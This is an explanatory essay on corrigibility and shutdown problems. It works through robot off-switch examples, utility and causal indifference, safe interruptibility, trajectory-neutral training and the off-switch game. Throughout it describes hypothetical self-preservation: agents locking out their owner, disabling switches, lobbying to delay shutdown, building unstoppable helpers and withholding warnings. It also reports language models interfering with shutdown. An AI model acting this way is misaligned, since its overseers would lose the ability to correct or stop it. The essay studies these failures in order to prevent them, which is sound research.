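# Whether controllable AI must model the behaviour of other agents

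## What it means to control an AI and to model another agent

People control an artificial intelligence (AI) when they can correct, redirect or stop it, and an AI is controllable if it does not undermine their ability to do so. Some designs for controllable AI require the machine to know almost nothing about the people in charge, while others work only if it can guess what they want or how they will react. A household robot with an off switch and an owner can illustrate the difference.

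Suppose a robot has a switch on its back that cuts the current to its motors. The switch works even if the robot doesn't know it has an owner. Problems start when the robot can choose actions that affect whether its owner presses the switch. Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015) put the threshold at the same point in *Corrigibility*. Programmers can easily make a simple agent stop at the press of a button (an agent is anything that chooses actions based on what it observes, such as a person, a robot or a program). This becomes harder once the agent can consider disabling its shutdown code, blocking the button, talking people out of pressing it or building new agents that have no button.

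An agent's policy is the rule that determines which action it takes in each situation. One way to arrive at a policy is to maximise expected utility, which means scoring every outcome, weighting each score by the outcome's probability, and taking the action with the highest average score.

Suppose a robot scores 10 for a clean kitchen and 0 if it is shut down early. If it works with the door open, its owner switches it off with probability 0.3, so the expected utility is 7. Locking the door takes time, which lowers the score for a clean kitchen to 9, but it also cuts the chance of a shutdown to 0.05. The expected utility is then 0.95 × 9, or 8.55, so the robot locks the door. With a cruder predictor that puts the chance of a shutdown at 0.3 whatever the robot does, locking the door is worth only 6.3, and the robot leaves it open. The robot defeats the switch here because it predicts its owner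 better. But the cruder robot is hardly safe either. If locking the door kept the cat out and saved a little time, it would do so without registering that its owner could no longer get in.

### The four conditions of corrigibility

Soares and colleagues called the property they wanted corrigibility. A corrigible agent tolerates or assists outside correction, and their definition requires at least four things of it:

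1. It tolerates, and preferably assists, its programmers' attempts to alter it or turn it off.
2. It does not attempt to manipulate or deceive them.
3. It tends to repair safety measures, such as shutdown buttons, when they break, or at least tells the programmers.
4. It preserves their ability to correct it or shut it down, even as it creates new subsystems or modifies itself.

The programmers here stand for the overseer, meaning whoever is entitled to instruct, correct and switch off the AI. Only the ban on manipulation and deception refers to her mind, because deceiving her means giving her a false belief, and manipulating her means influencing her choices by bypassing or impairing her judgement. The other conditions concern buttons, subsystems and what the overseer is able to do. A robot could solder a loose wire on its own switch with no idea of what its owner thinks. The word "assists"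 is a partial exception, because helping someone can require knowing what she intends. An owner who reaches out may be about to press the switch or take a cup off the shelf, and the robot has to tell which in order to help her press the switch.

A formal version of the definition shows the same split. Carey and Everitt (2023), in *Human Control*, define obedience as

P(S = 0 | do(H = 0)) = 1,

where H = 0 is a request to shut down, S = 0 means that the system and any agents it has created do shut down, and "do" means that the request is imposed from outside, whatever the person would otherwise have said. The formula has no term for her beliefs or values. On their account it nonetheless captures the first, third and fourth conditions, since a broken button or a runaway subagent would stop the request from taking effect. They find the ban on manipulation harder to place. The 2015 wording forbids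 *attempts* to manipulate, so it concerns the agent's intentions as well as its behaviour, and a direct formal version would probably need a theory of intent.

Soares and colleagues considered adding a penalty for deception to the robot's scores, but rejected the idea. An agent that still gains from misleading its programmers has reason to search for ways of changing their beliefs that the penalty's definition of deception doesn't cover. They would prefer a system that never searches for such ways.

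The same paper also lists five requirements for a narrower problem, an agent with a shutdown button, and Nayebi (2026) restates that list as the definition of corrigibility. The agent shuts down when someone presses the button, does not prevent the press, does not cause it, builds only successors that also obey, and otherwise pursues its normal goal. These requirements do not cover the overseer's beliefs, so lying to her matters only insofar as it changes whether she presses the button. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad, 2026) narrows the problem again and drops the ban on causing a shutdown request, because an agent whose actions would lead to catastrophe may do well to encourage one. A robot that calls out "the pan is on fire, switch me off" has caused the press, but few owners would object. That call differs from manipulation in its effect on the owner's judgement, which cannot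 be determined from the button press alone.

### A ladder of modelling

"Modelling" another agent can mean very little or a great deal. *Autonomous Agents Modelling Other Agents* (Albrecht and Stone, 2017) defines a model as a function that takes part of the observed history and returns a prediction about the other agent, such as its next action, goals or beliefs. It helps to rank these possibilities from least to most demanding.

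At the simplest level, the robot has no model of its owner. It treats her as a moving obstacle and her pressing the switch as an event like a power cut. *Adaptive Theory of Mind for LLM-based Multi-Agent Coordination* (Mu, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) similarly defines its simplest agent as one that treats its partner as part of the environment. The drawback is instability. According to the *Proceedings of the 2nd Workshop on Advancing Artificial Intelligence* (2026), other agents keep changing what happens next in ways that simple prediction treats as noise.

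The next kind of model uses statistics of behaviour. The owner switched the robot off on 6 of the last 20 evenings, so the robot estimates the chance of being switched off tonight at 0.3. Game theorists have used such counts since 1951 in a method called "fictitious play". Finer counts, by weekday or by room, predict better but quickly become too numerous to manage. If a prediction depends on the last five observations and each can take ten values, the robot needs up to 100,000 separate tallies. Raw counts also can't help the robot predict behaviour in a situation it has never met.

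Inferring its owner's goals helps a robot predict what she will do in new situations. The robot assumes that she is maximising a utility function it cannot observe, and infers that function from her actions. If she switches the robot off when the telephone rings and when a film starts, she probably wants quiet, so the robot can expect her to switch it off on the first evening she brings home a baby. Albrecht and Stone point out that this method assumes the other agent is rational. If the owner hits the switch by mistake while half asleep, the robot will draw odd conclusions about her wishes.

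A robot may know what its owner wants and still mispredict what she will do, because people act on what they believe. Psychologists call the ability to attribute beliefs, knowledge and goals to others, and to predict their behaviour from these, theory of mind. In the standard test, a child hears a story in which Sally puts a marble in a basket and leaves the room, and Anne moves it to a box while she is away. The child is then asked where Sally will look for the marble when she comes back. The right answer is the basket, and a child who says "the box" has not separated Sally's belief from the facts. Cuzzolin (2026), in *A Formal Definition and Meta-model for a Machine Theory of Mind*, says these abilities appear at about three to four years of age. A machine's success on the classic stories is weak evidence that it has theory of mind. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) notes that one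 version, about a boy called Maxi and his chocolate, is all over the internet along with its answer, and so is probably in the training data.

A false-belief test for the robot could involve its off switch. Suppose the wire behind the switch has come loose, and the owner, who saw the switch work yesterday, doesn't know. In an emergency, a robot that tracks only the facts would expect her to pull the plug from the wall, while one that tracks her beliefs would expect her to reach for the dead switch. The second robot can work out why she needs to be told about the fault, though a fixed rule to report every fault would also ensure that she was told. The same understanding would enable the robot to stay silent about the fault and keep running when she tries to switch it off.

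Psychologists disagree about how people model other minds. Some think people use something like a theory of how minds work, while others think people imagine themselves in the other person's place and work out what they themselves would do. Cuzzolin recommends the second method as a machine's starting point when it has no evidence about someone. But the method assumes that the two minds work alike, which is a large assumption for a robot because it doesn't get tired or embarrassed.

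On a higher rung, the robot predicts how its owner will react to its own actions, such as whether she will press the switch if it starts the vacuum cleaner at ten at night. This doesn't require a model of her goals or beliefs. Albrecht and Stone describe agents that just keep separate counts of the other agent's actions for each action of their own. The formal model in Soares and colleagues represents the programmers only as a probability that the agent will observe a press, given its first action. A prediction of this kind was also all the robot needed to work out that locking the door was to its advantage. The ladder therefore orders models by what they predict, and an agent can reach a high rung without being capable of everything on the lower ones.

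The highest level of modelling involves beliefs about beliefs. The owner has learned to expect the robot to stop when she frowns, so she frowns and leaves the switch alone. To understand the frown, the robot has to understand what she expects of it. Deeper modelling does not always help. Mu and colleagues give the example of two cars meeting on a narrow road, where each driver anticipates the other and both swerve to the same side. They had pairs of AI agents play a repeated game in which both score only if they choose different options. The pair scored 0 out of a possible 75 when each agent predicted its partner's choice while assuming the partner was not doing the same, but scored all 75 when only one agent did this and the other acted without predicting.

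### The overseer, other people and other machines

The four conditions refer only to the programmers. A robot could meet all of them and still lie to a burglar about where its owner is hiding. To avoid accidents, the robot may need to predict where a visiting toddler will crawl, but the owner's switch works the same whether or not the robot makes that prediction.

The robot has to know who its overseer is. *Corrigibility in AI systems*, a research proposal with Stuart Russell of the University of California at Berkeley as principal investigator, says the agent should be convinced that a command comes from its authorised operator and that nobody is coercing her. A password might establish the first point, but the second requires some inference about her situation, so even plain obedience can require the robot to model her. The proposal also distinguishes between representing the human mathematically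 as an outside element of the environment and as a player who acts jointly with the machine. The off-switch game takes the second approach. As *Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) summarises it, an AI accepts shutdown because it pursues a person's utility without being certain what that is.

The fourth condition covers machines that the robot builds, but not other AI agents, such as a neighbour's robot that happens to park against its switch. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) describes how AI agents that model one another badly duplicate work, leave gaps in coverage and fail to coordinate, even when each agent behaves rationally given what it knows. These are failures to get a job done, and they may or may not also weaken anyone's ability to stop the machines.

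### Three senses of "requires"

The claim that control requires a model of the overseer may mean that control is impossible without one. A single counterexample would refute that claim, and a weak robot that people can stop by switching off its power is one. But this example doesn't show whether people could control a robot without such a model if it could think of locking the door to keep them away from the switch.

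A weaker claim is that an AI can be controlled without a model of other agents, but will be useless or unsafe in practice. A robot that freezes whenever a person enters the room is easy to control but never finishes cleaning the floor. Thorstad calls the performance lost to a safety measure a "safety tax". The robot that locks its owner out because of the cat is unsafe. Testing such a claim requires measuring how well the system works and how often it does harm, with and without the model.

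A model of other agents may also arise in any system capable enough to be worth controlling, whether or not its designers wanted it. If so, it would be hard to build such a system without it modelling people. The best evidence concerns world models. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) warns that the term covers many different things, from learned simulators to video generators. Here, it means an internal predictor of how the environment changes after each action.

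Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, proved that an agent able to reach many different multi-step goals must contain such a predictor. Let n be the largest number of successive sub-goals the agent can handle, and let δ be its failure rate relative to the best possible agent. If P is the true probability that a given action in a given state leads to a given next state, then anyone who can query the agent's policy can recover P with an error of at most

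√( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) ).

For a probability of 0.5 and a δ of 0.1, the bound is about 0.11 when n is 51 and about 0.05 when n is 201.

The method recovers the probability that the owner will press the switch by giving the robot a series of choices between two goals. One is to vacuum in her presence n times with at most k presses, and the other is to do so with more than k. The robot's first move shows which goal it treats as easier. As k rises, a competent robot changes from the second goal to the first near her typical number of presses, and dividing that value of k by n gives an estimate of how likely she is to press the switch each time. Richens and colleagues also tested a simplified procedure in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. It recovered the probabilities with a low average error even though the agents failed completely at some goals.

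An older result, the good regulator theorem of 1970, is often taken to show that whatever controls a system must be a model of it. Richens and colleagues object that the "model" in that theorem can be a policy that takes the same action in every state, which predicts nothing. Their own theorem does not apply to an agent that cares only about the immediate result of its next action, and they prove that such an agent's policy need not reveal anything about the probabilities. For the agents it does cover, the theorem shows that the policy contains this information, but not that the agent uses it to plan. It also assumes that the probabilities are fixed, which is false if an owner grows wary of her robot, and that every state can be reached from every other, which requires somebody to turn the robot back on after each press of the off switch. The
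original theorem also assumed that the agent sees the whole state of its environment, but *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extended the result to partly hidden environments and to agents that randomise.

The 2025 theorem, applied to the robot, yields a prediction of what the owner will do after each of the robot's actions. This is the rung of reactions, which doesn't include her goals or beliefs. Even on this rung, the guarantee is weak for rare events. If she presses the switch one time in a thousand, the theorem permits an error of about 0.003 when n is 201 and δ is 0.1, which is three times the probability of a press. A robot could therefore satisfy the theorem while treating the press as impossible.

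## Agents made indifferent to being switched off

The robot in the previous section locked the door because it predicted that an open door would lead to a shutdown, which would lower its score. Several designs are meant to keep a shutdown from affecting the score. If they work, the robot has no use for predicting when its owner will press the switch. These designs are the best evidence that people could control a capable machine that has no model of them.

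### A payment for being shut down

The oldest design is utility indifference, which Stuart Armstrong proposed in 2010. Suppose a robot gets a utility of 10 from finishing its task and 0 from being shut down. Its owner will press the off switch with probability 0.3, but the robot can disable the switch first, which lowers its utility by 1. An ordinary agent that maximises expected utility disables the switch, because that yields 10 − 1 = 9, while leaving the switch alone yields 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 0 = 7.

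Under utility indifference, the robot receives a compensating reward whenever its owner shuts it down. The reward is the score the robot could have expected without the shutdown minus the score it expects after the shutdown, here 10 − 0 = 10. Leaving the switch alone is now worth 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × (0 + 10) = 10 and disabling it is still worth 9, so the robot leaves it alone.

Write p for the chance of a press, N for the expected score if no press comes, and S for the expected score if one does. The compensated robot's expected utility is

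(1 − p)N + p(S + (N − S)) = N.

The chance p cancels, so its value makes no difference. Talking the owner out of pressing the switch or goading her into it would change only p, so the robot gains nothing from either. It still stops when she presses, because the designers choose a shutdown score that heavily penalises staying on. By then the robot's earlier actions have fixed the compensation, and it can only lose by ignoring her.

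*Corrigibility with Utility Preservation* (Holtman, 2020) uses a simulated car factory to show that the compensation has to be exact. An AI builds ten cars per time step. Each petrol car earns it 2 points until the public presses a button to end their production, and loses it 2 points after that. Electric cars earn 1 point throughout. The AI can instead build nine petrol cars and use the spare capacity to lobby for a later press, giving up 2 points. A step before the press is worth 10 points more than a step after it, so if lobbying delays the press by 0.6 of a step, the AI gains about 6 points for the 2 it gives up, and it lobbies. When Holtman raised the reward for electric cars after the press to 2 points, the lobbying stopped. At 1.5 points the AI still lobbied for a later press, and at 2.5 it lobbied for an earlier one. Designers would struggle to set the right value in advance, and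 if people chose it at the time of the press, the AI could lobby them about that instead. Armstrong's answer was to have the agent calculate the compensation itself when the button is pressed.

That calculation still needs a forecast of how the task would have gone, and the forecast may include people. If the owner rarely presses the switch when she is out, an evening without a press probably means the kitchen is empty, and N should reflect that. But the robot can predict her behaviour the way it predicts the weather. Holtman's formal model includes people, their emotions and their institutions in a single function that gives the probability of each next state of the world, and it has no separate part that represents what anyone wants or believes.

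### Planning for both instructions

Since p has dropped out, the robot plans as if the press will never come. It will start frying an egg at five to ten even if its owner switches it off at ten every night. It may also build a helper that she cannot stop. Suppose a helper with no switch would raise the value of the task from 10 to 14, and the designers have set a penalty of 100 if any machine is still running after a press. With the helper, a shutdown is worth −100, so the compensation rises to 14 − (−100) = 114. The shutdown and the compensation then add up to 14, so the compensation cancels the penalty and the robot builds the helper.

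Causal indifference, which Jessica Taylor proposed in 2016, avoids the refund. The robot scores each plan twice, once for a world in which its owner asks it to stop and once for a world in which she does not, and adds the results. In the notation of Carey and Everitt, it maximises

E[Rᴺ | do(H = 1)] + E[Rˢ | do(H = 0)],

where Rᴺ is the normal score, Rˢ is the shutdown score and H = 0 is a request to shut down. Because "do" imposes each instruction from outside, the robot's influence on which one arrives does not count. The plan with the helper now scores 14 − 100 = −86 and the plan without it scores 10 + 0 = 10, so the robot does not build the helper. It would also leave the egg in the fridge, provided that the shutdown score penalised fires.

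This robot has to know what follows if it is asked to shut down and what follows if it isn't, but it doesn't have to estimate how likely a request is. Carey and Everitt's proof that its owner keeps control requires that at least one obedient policy exist. Their proof for utility indifference has a much stronger requirement, that none of the first steps the robot would choose can destroy its ability to obey. Both proofs also assume that the owner will ask for a shutdown whenever one is needed, as long as the robot has no reason to influence her, but neither design ensures this.

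### Learners that ignore interruptions

So far the robot has planned with scores its designers wrote. Many machines instead use reinforcement learning, in which an agent tries actions, receives a numerical reward after each one and adjusts its policy to collect more. Interruptions can teach such an agent the wrong policy. Orseau and Armstrong's *Safely Interruptible Agents* (2016) describes a warehouse robot that earns 1 for carrying in a box from outside and 0.6 for sorting boxes indoors. It rains half the time, and when it does, a person shuts the robot down and carries it inside, which earns it 0. A trip outside therefore earns 0.5 on average, so the robot learns to stay indoors, although its employers value the trips more.

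Orseau and Armstrong treat an interruption as a temporary takeover of the robot's policy. A signal makes the robot follow a different rule, such as "stop moving", before its own policy resumes. They call the robot safely interruptible if, after any number of takeovers, the policy it learns still approaches the one that would be best if nobody ever interrupted it again. In *Interruptibility*, Yudkowsky (2017) says more simply that interrupting an agent must not teach it to avoid interruptions.

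Some learning algorithms already have this property. Q-learning estimates the value of each action in each situation. After every step, it updates the estimate using the reward plus the value of the best next action, whether or not the robot takes that action. A similar algorithm, Sarsa, uses the action the robot takes next, even if someone forced it. Suppose vacuuming the living room is worth 10, and on three visits in ten the owner stops the robot, which is worth 0. If later rewards count in full, Q-learning values entering the room at 10 and Sarsa values it at 7. A robot trained with Sarsa may then prefer a hallway worth 8 where nobody interrupts it. A small change to Sarsa fixes this. After an interruption, the modified algorithm updates its estimate using an action drawn from the robot's own policy instead of the forced one.

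The probability of interruption in Orseau and Armstrong's equations is the chance that the robot obeys a signal a person has already sent, so it does not describe the person's behaviour. The designers start it below 1, because constant interruptions could keep the robot from exploring, and raise it towards 1 over time. As a result, some signals have no effect early in training.

The proof for Q-learning assumes a finite set of situations, each reachable from every other, and endless exploration. Orseau and Armstrong extended the result to an idealised agent that can learn any deterministic computable environment, but they left open whether it holds for methods that adjust the policy directly. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017), which includes a test where a learner can step on a button to disable its interruption, lists one such method, policy gradient, as unsafe without a modification, as it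 does Sarsa. This matters because developers commonly use policy-gradient methods to train language models. Orseau and Armstrong also suspected that scheduled interruptions might need a completely different solution. A robot that stops at two every morning should finish or secure its work beforehand, but it has no reason to do so if it acts as if nobody will ever interrupt it.

### Agents with no preference about how long they run

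Elliott Thornley's proposal changes the agent's preferences without changing its scores. Ordinary indifference is fragile because, if an agent is exactly indifferent between a short run and a long one, any small improvement to the long run makes the agent prefer it and gives the agent a reason to resist shutdown. *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency* (Thornley, 2025) describes an agent that has preferences only between trajectories of the same length, where a trajectory is everything the agent does and encounters until its shutdown. No improvement, however large, makes this agent prefer a longer trajectory to a shorter one.

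"Preference" here refers only to behaviour. An agent prefers one option to another if it always chooses it, and lacks a preference if it chooses between them at random. In Thornley's ice cream example, someone might choose at random between pistachio and mint, and also between pistachio and mint with chocolate chips, yet always take mint with chips over plain mint. No single set of scores can represent these choices, because pistachio would have to score the same as both kinds of mint, while mint with chips would have to score higher than plain mint.

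Thornley avoids the more obvious plan of training an agent to dislike resisting shutdown because the agent would have to learn what counts as resistance, which depends on what people want. A robot that avoids shutdown by manipulating its owner is resisting, but one that avoids it by doing good work is not. Thornley's training target instead depends on the length of a trajectory, which a clock can measure, so the proposal should work even for an agent that cares only about making paperclips.

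Thornley proves that these preferences, together with some other conditions, lead to a rule called Neutrality+. When options leave the same trajectory lengths possible, the agent compares them by adding up the expected utility at each length, ignoring how likely each length is. Suppose that in the earlier robot example, disabling the switch still leaves a small chance of a shutdown. Leaving the switch alone scores 0 for the short trajectory and 10 for the long one, a total of 10. Disabling it scores −1 and 9, a total of 8. The robot therefore leaves the switch alone and, as with the compensating reward, the 0.3 probability doesn't affect its choice.

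Such training has a practical purpose, since Schlatter and colleagues found in 2026 that some language models interfered with a shutdown mechanism while trying to finish a task, as Davaripour (2026) recounts in *Guarded Gradient-Based Activation Steering of Shutdown Responses in Qwen3.5-0.8B*. The training method makes an agent play the same small game many times without remembering earlier rounds. In each round it can collect coins, and it can press a button that delays its shutdown. For a coin of value c, the reward is

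λ^(a − (i − 1)/k) × c/m,

where λ is a constant between 0 and 1, i is the number of the round, a is how often the agent has already chosen this trajectory length, k is the number of lengths available and m is the most it could have collected at this length. With λ at 0.9 and two lengths, an agent that chose the short trajectory in both of the first two rounds has its reward multiplied by 0.9 if it does so again and by about 1.11 if it switches. Because it cannot remember what it chose, the best it can do is to pick a length at random and then collect as much as possible.

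Thornley and several co-authors first tried this with simple agents in *Towards Shutdownable Agents via Stochastic Choice*. In *Towards Shutdownable Agents*, Cullen, Garland and colleagues (2026) then tested whether the habit carries over to new situations. They trained neural networks with two standard algorithms on 976 small grids and tested them on 200 grids with unfamiliar layouts. The agents from the two algorithms scored 0.75 and 0.77 for neutrality, which reaches 1 when an agent chooses each of two lengths half the time. They scored 0.74 and 0.75 for usefulness, the share of available coins an agent collects for its chosen length. These usefulness scores were 11% and 18% higher than those of agents with an ordinary reward. The researchers suspect that random choice kept the agents from memorising the training grids. A language model that answered written versions of the game scored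 1.0 for usefulness and 0.96 for neutrality.

A perfectly neutral agent in these grids delays its own shutdown half the time, so a high score is not evidence of obedience. The safety case depends on Thornley's further argument that, in a less predictable world, an agent with these preferences will not give anything up to change when it is shut down. An online summary of the work, also titled *Towards Shutdownable Agents*, reports a more direct test in which language models could give something up to influence the timing. For a Qwen model, training cut the average probability of doing so from 0.62 to 0.30, and the share of prompts on which it was the most likely choice from 0.59 to 0.01. For a Llama model, the same figures fell from 0.42 to 0.23 and from 0.53 to 0.00. These are large improvements, but Neutrality+ requires a probability of zero.

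Thorstad objects that neutral agents perform worse. Suppose an agent can collect a coin worth 2 in the short trajectory or one worth 4 in the long trajectory. An ordinary agent takes the 4, while a neutral one averages 3, yet both score 1 for usefulness because the score only compares trajectories of equal length. If the second coin were worth 400, the neutral agent would average 201. Thorstad argues that longer trajectories are often better because the agent can keep doing good in them. Cullen and colleagues accept that the number of coins is closer to the everyday meaning of usefulness, but an agent that maximised it would always choose the longer trajectory, which is the preference they are trying to remove.

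### Wanting to be shut down, or not knowing about it

Another way to stop an AI from resisting shutdown is to make shutdown its main goal. In *Shutdown Safety Valves for Advanced AI*, Conitzer (2026) imagines an AI enclosed in two software barriers, with an off button between them. Its secondary goal is useful work, which it pursues while it cannot reach the button. The designers deliberately make the inner barrier weak enough that any dangerous ability will get the AI through it. If they fear manipulation, for example, they can make the barrier open when the AI solves a set of theory-of-mind puzzles. The AI would then switch itself off once it became good at modelling minds, provided the puzzles were easier than manipulating its users.

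The goal also creates hazards. An AI might bring about its shutdown by destroying everything around it, or first build other powerful systems to make sure that it stays off. It might delay pressing the button while it changes the world to suit its plan. Conitzer also doubts that people would leave the system off. After each shutdown they would be tempted to restart it with a stronger inner barrier, until the shutdown mechanism no longer worked when it should. If the AI ran for years before reaching the button, people might depend on it by then.

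A cruder design keeps the agent ignorant. Cullen and colleagues mention one version, in which the agent believes that shutdown is impossible. In the worked example, this would set the predicted chance of a press to zero, so leaving the switch alone would again be worth 10 against 9. The compensated robot reaches the same answer while knowing that its owner may press the switch. The ignorant robot relies on a false belief, which it could correct by reading its own manual or seeing a neighbour's robot switched off. Thornley expects that agents aware enough of the world to do useful work will recognise that shutdown is possible. Preserving the false belief would then mean keeping the robot from learning about its own switch, and a robot that doesn't know about the switch cannot maintain it.

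### What an indifferent robot neglects

Being controllable involves keeping the off switch working as well as leaving it alone. If a wire works loose, a robot with utility indifference has no reason to spend a minute soldering it, because a working switch affects only what happens after a press, and the compensation cancels any effect on the robot's utility. Similarly, a neutral agent of Thornley's kind ignores the fault because it will not give anything up to make shutdown more or less likely. Thornley limits the proposal to agents that allow shutdown and sets aside the repair of safety measures. Safe interruptibility concerns only what a robot learns from interruptions, so it gives no reason to mend the switch.

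Causal indifference does give the robot a reason to keep its off switch working. In the world where the owner has pressed the switch, a loose wire would keep the motors running and incur the penalty, so the robot solders the wire. It refuses to build unstoppable helpers for the same reason. It has to understand wiring and helpers, but not what its owner thinks. Holtman also proves that an agent with the self-calculated compensation will build only helpers that obey shutdown commands, and will protect the key parts of its own safety layer. The proof assumes that nothing in the world is strong enough to break that layer.

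Neither utility indifference nor causal indifference protects the owner's access to the switch. Suppose the switch is in the kitchen, and the robot locks the door to keep out the cat, which raises the value of its task from 10 to 10.5. Under utility indifference, the robot counts the extra 0.5 but not the owner's loss of access. Causal indifference has the same flaw, because its calculation assumes that she has pressed the switch, whether or not she could reach it. To notice the problem, the robot would have to predict where she can walk and reach, which requires a model of her body but not of her mind. A fixed rule against blocking the switch would cover the obvious cases without either model.

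It is harder to make an indifferent robot keep its owner informed. Information helps an owner control a robot by changing her decision about whether to press the off switch, but an indifferent robot gains nothing by changing that decision. It therefore has no reason either to lie to her about a gas leak or to tell her about it. Carey and Everitt find this problem in both causal indifference and the older design. The robot's motive to inform her has to come from an additional rule or goal, such as a requirement that it keep her able to judge when to stop it.

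The simplest addition is a rule to report every fault. This needs no model of the owner, but it would miss a plan that endangers her without containing a fault. Suppose the robot intends to clean the worktop with bleach and then the sink with vinegar. Bleach and vinegar give off chlorine gas when mixed. If the robot lists all four hundred steps of the evening's work, she will probably miss the two that are dangerous together. To point them out, it has to predict what she already knows and what would make her switch it off.

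## An AI that defers because the overseer's choice is evidence

An indifferent robot lets its owner press the off switch because it loses nothing when she does. Another family of designs gives the robot a reason to value her decision. The robot aims to do what is good for its owner but is unsure what that is, so it treats her choice to stop it as evidence. Researchers call this kind of arrangement an assistance game, in which a person and an AI share one goal that only the person knows at the start. Control here does depend on a model of the overseer, because the robot defers to her only while it believes certain things about her.

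### The off-switch game

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) reduced the idea to one robot, one person and two decisions. Suppose a robot is tidying its owner's kitchen and considers shredding a pile of old papers on the table. It moves first and has three options. It can shred the papers without consulting her, switch itself off, or tell her its plan and wait for her to either let it go ahead or press the off switch. If U is what shredding the papers is worth to her, and a stopped robot is worth 0, the robot and its owner share the following payoffs:

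| Robot's move | Owner presses the switch | Owner lets it go ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Shred at once | U | U |
| Announce the plan and wait | 0 | U |
| Switch itself off | 0 | 0 |

The owner knows U because she knows what is in the pile, but the robot has only probabilities. Suppose it gives a probability of 0.7 to the papers being rubbish, in which case shredding them is worth 4, and 0.3 to the pile containing something she needs, in which case shredding them is worth −6. Shredding at once is then worth 0.7 × 4 − 0.3 × 6 = 1.0 on average, which is better than the 0 the robot gets by switching itself off. But if the owner is rational, she will let the robot go ahead only when shredding is good for her. Waiting for her decision is therefore worth 0.7 × 4 + 0.3 × 0 = 2.8 on average, so the robot waits.

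In general, let π(U) be the probability that she lets the robot go ahead when the action is worth U to her. The robot's incentive to defer is the value of waiting minus the value of its best alternative:

Δ = E[π(U)U] − max{E[U], 0}.

In the example, Δ is 2.8 − 1.0 = 1.8. For a rational owner, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that the formula reduces to

Δ = min{P(U > 0) E[U | U > 0], P(U < 0) E[−U | U < 0]}.

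The first quantity, 2.8 here, is how much the robot gains by waiting rather than switching itself off, and the second, 1.8, is how much it gains by waiting rather than shredding at once. Neither can be negative, so a robot with a rational owner never does worse by waiting, and it does strictly better whenever it thinks the action could be either good or bad. The same reasoning shows that free information never hurts a decision-maker. Even a confident robot would wait. If the probability that the papers are rubbish were 0.99, shredding at once would be worth 3.90 and waiting 3.96, a gain of only 0.06.

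### A press that carries no information

All of this depends on the owner's decision being connected to U. Suppose the robot treats her as a part of its environment that lets it go ahead with fixed probability p, whatever the papers contain. Waiting is then worth p × E[U], which is never more than the better of acting and switching off. If the owner decides by tossing a coin, waiting is worth 0.5 × 1.0 = 0.5 and acting is worth 1.0, so the robot shreds the papers without asking. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compare such an arbitrary press of the off switch to a lightning strike, and the robot has no reason to stay exposed to either.

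The robot cannot tell a rational owner from a faulty switch by counting presses. A rational owner stops it 30% of the time, because 30% of such piles contain something she needs. A faulty switch that trips at random 30% of the time produces the same count, but waiting for it is worth only 0.7 × 1.0 = 0.7. The robot should defer to the owner and bypass the faulty switch. To tell them apart, it has to model the owner as someone who acts on her goals, which is a richer model than a tally. It doesn't have to be good at predicting her, though. It expects a press with probability 0.3 in both cases, and it only needs to believe that its owner will press the switch if the papers matter to her.

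The robot also has to be unsure what its owner wants. If it were certain that shredding was worth 4, waiting for a rational owner would also be worth 4, and any chance of a mistaken press would make it better to act at once. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that a robot that is certain about U has a reason to bypass its owner unless she is perfectly rational.

### An owner who makes mistakes

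Few owners are perfectly rational. Suppose she makes the wrong decision with probability e, whether the papers are rubbish or not. Waiting is then worth

0.7 × 4 × (1 − e) − 0.3 × 6 × e = 2.8 − 4.6e.

If she errs half the time (e = 0.5), her choice is again a coin toss, and waiting is worth 0.5. Waiting and shredding at once are both worth 1.0 when e is 1.8/4.6, or about 0.39. If the robot thinks she errs more often than that, it stops deferring.

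Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues (2017), in *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game*, derived the general version of this calculation. It works for any beliefs the robot has about U, and it allows different error rates for good and bad actions. If the owner allows every action, useful or harmful, waiting is worth 2.8 − 1.8 = 1.0, the same as shredding at once, so her inattention gives the robot no reason to bypass her. If she stops every harmful action, the robot bypasses her only when she also stops more than about 64% of the useful ones. A robot that is inclined to act therefore has a reason to evade an owner who stops too many useful actions, but not one who only fails to stop harmful ones.

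People probably make fewer mistakes when more is at stake. To capture this, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues used a model called noisy rationality, in which the owner lets the robot go ahead with probability

π(U) = 1 / (1 + exp(−U/β)).

When β is close to 0 she is nearly always right, and when it is very large she is tossing a coin. With a β of 2, she lets the robot shred rubbish 88% of the time and papers she needs 5% of the time, so waiting is worth about 2.4. The robot stops deferring when β passes about 10.8. If the robot's beliefs about U follow a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ², the incentive to defer becomes

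Δ = σ² E[π′(U)] − |μ| P(C),

where π′ is the rate at which her willingness to let the robot go ahead rises with U, and C is the event that she overrules the robot's best guess. The first term grows with the robot's uncertainty and with how closely her decisions follow what is good for her. The second is what the robot would lose if she overruled it at random.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues illustrate the trade-off with a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool with no adult on board. The car should not offer the toddler an off switch, because the car is almost certain what it ought to do and the toddler pressing the switch would be almost no evidence about whether something was wrong.

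Few people would want the car to obey the toddler, but the same arithmetic applies to competent adults. If the robot's confidence that the papers are rubbish rises from 0.7 to 0.99, the error rate at which it stops deferring drops from 39% to about 1.5%. It would then stop deferring even to a careful owner who is wrong one time in fifty.

Designers can't solve this by making the robot permanently unsure of what its owner wants. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues simulated a robot built for customers with varying tastes and found that exaggerating its uncertainty strengthened its incentive to wait but made it less useful. The loss was greater when the robot had more actions to choose from, because a robot that doubts everything it knows about its owner can't work out which plan to propose to her.

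### A robot with the wrong model of its owner

So far the robot has known how often its owner errs and what she might care about. In practice it would have to learn both from her behaviour. *Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) studies a robot that receives an order at every step and may disobey. The person scores each action by a weighted sum of its features, and only she knows the weights. The robot estimates the weights from her orders and takes the action that scores best on its estimate.

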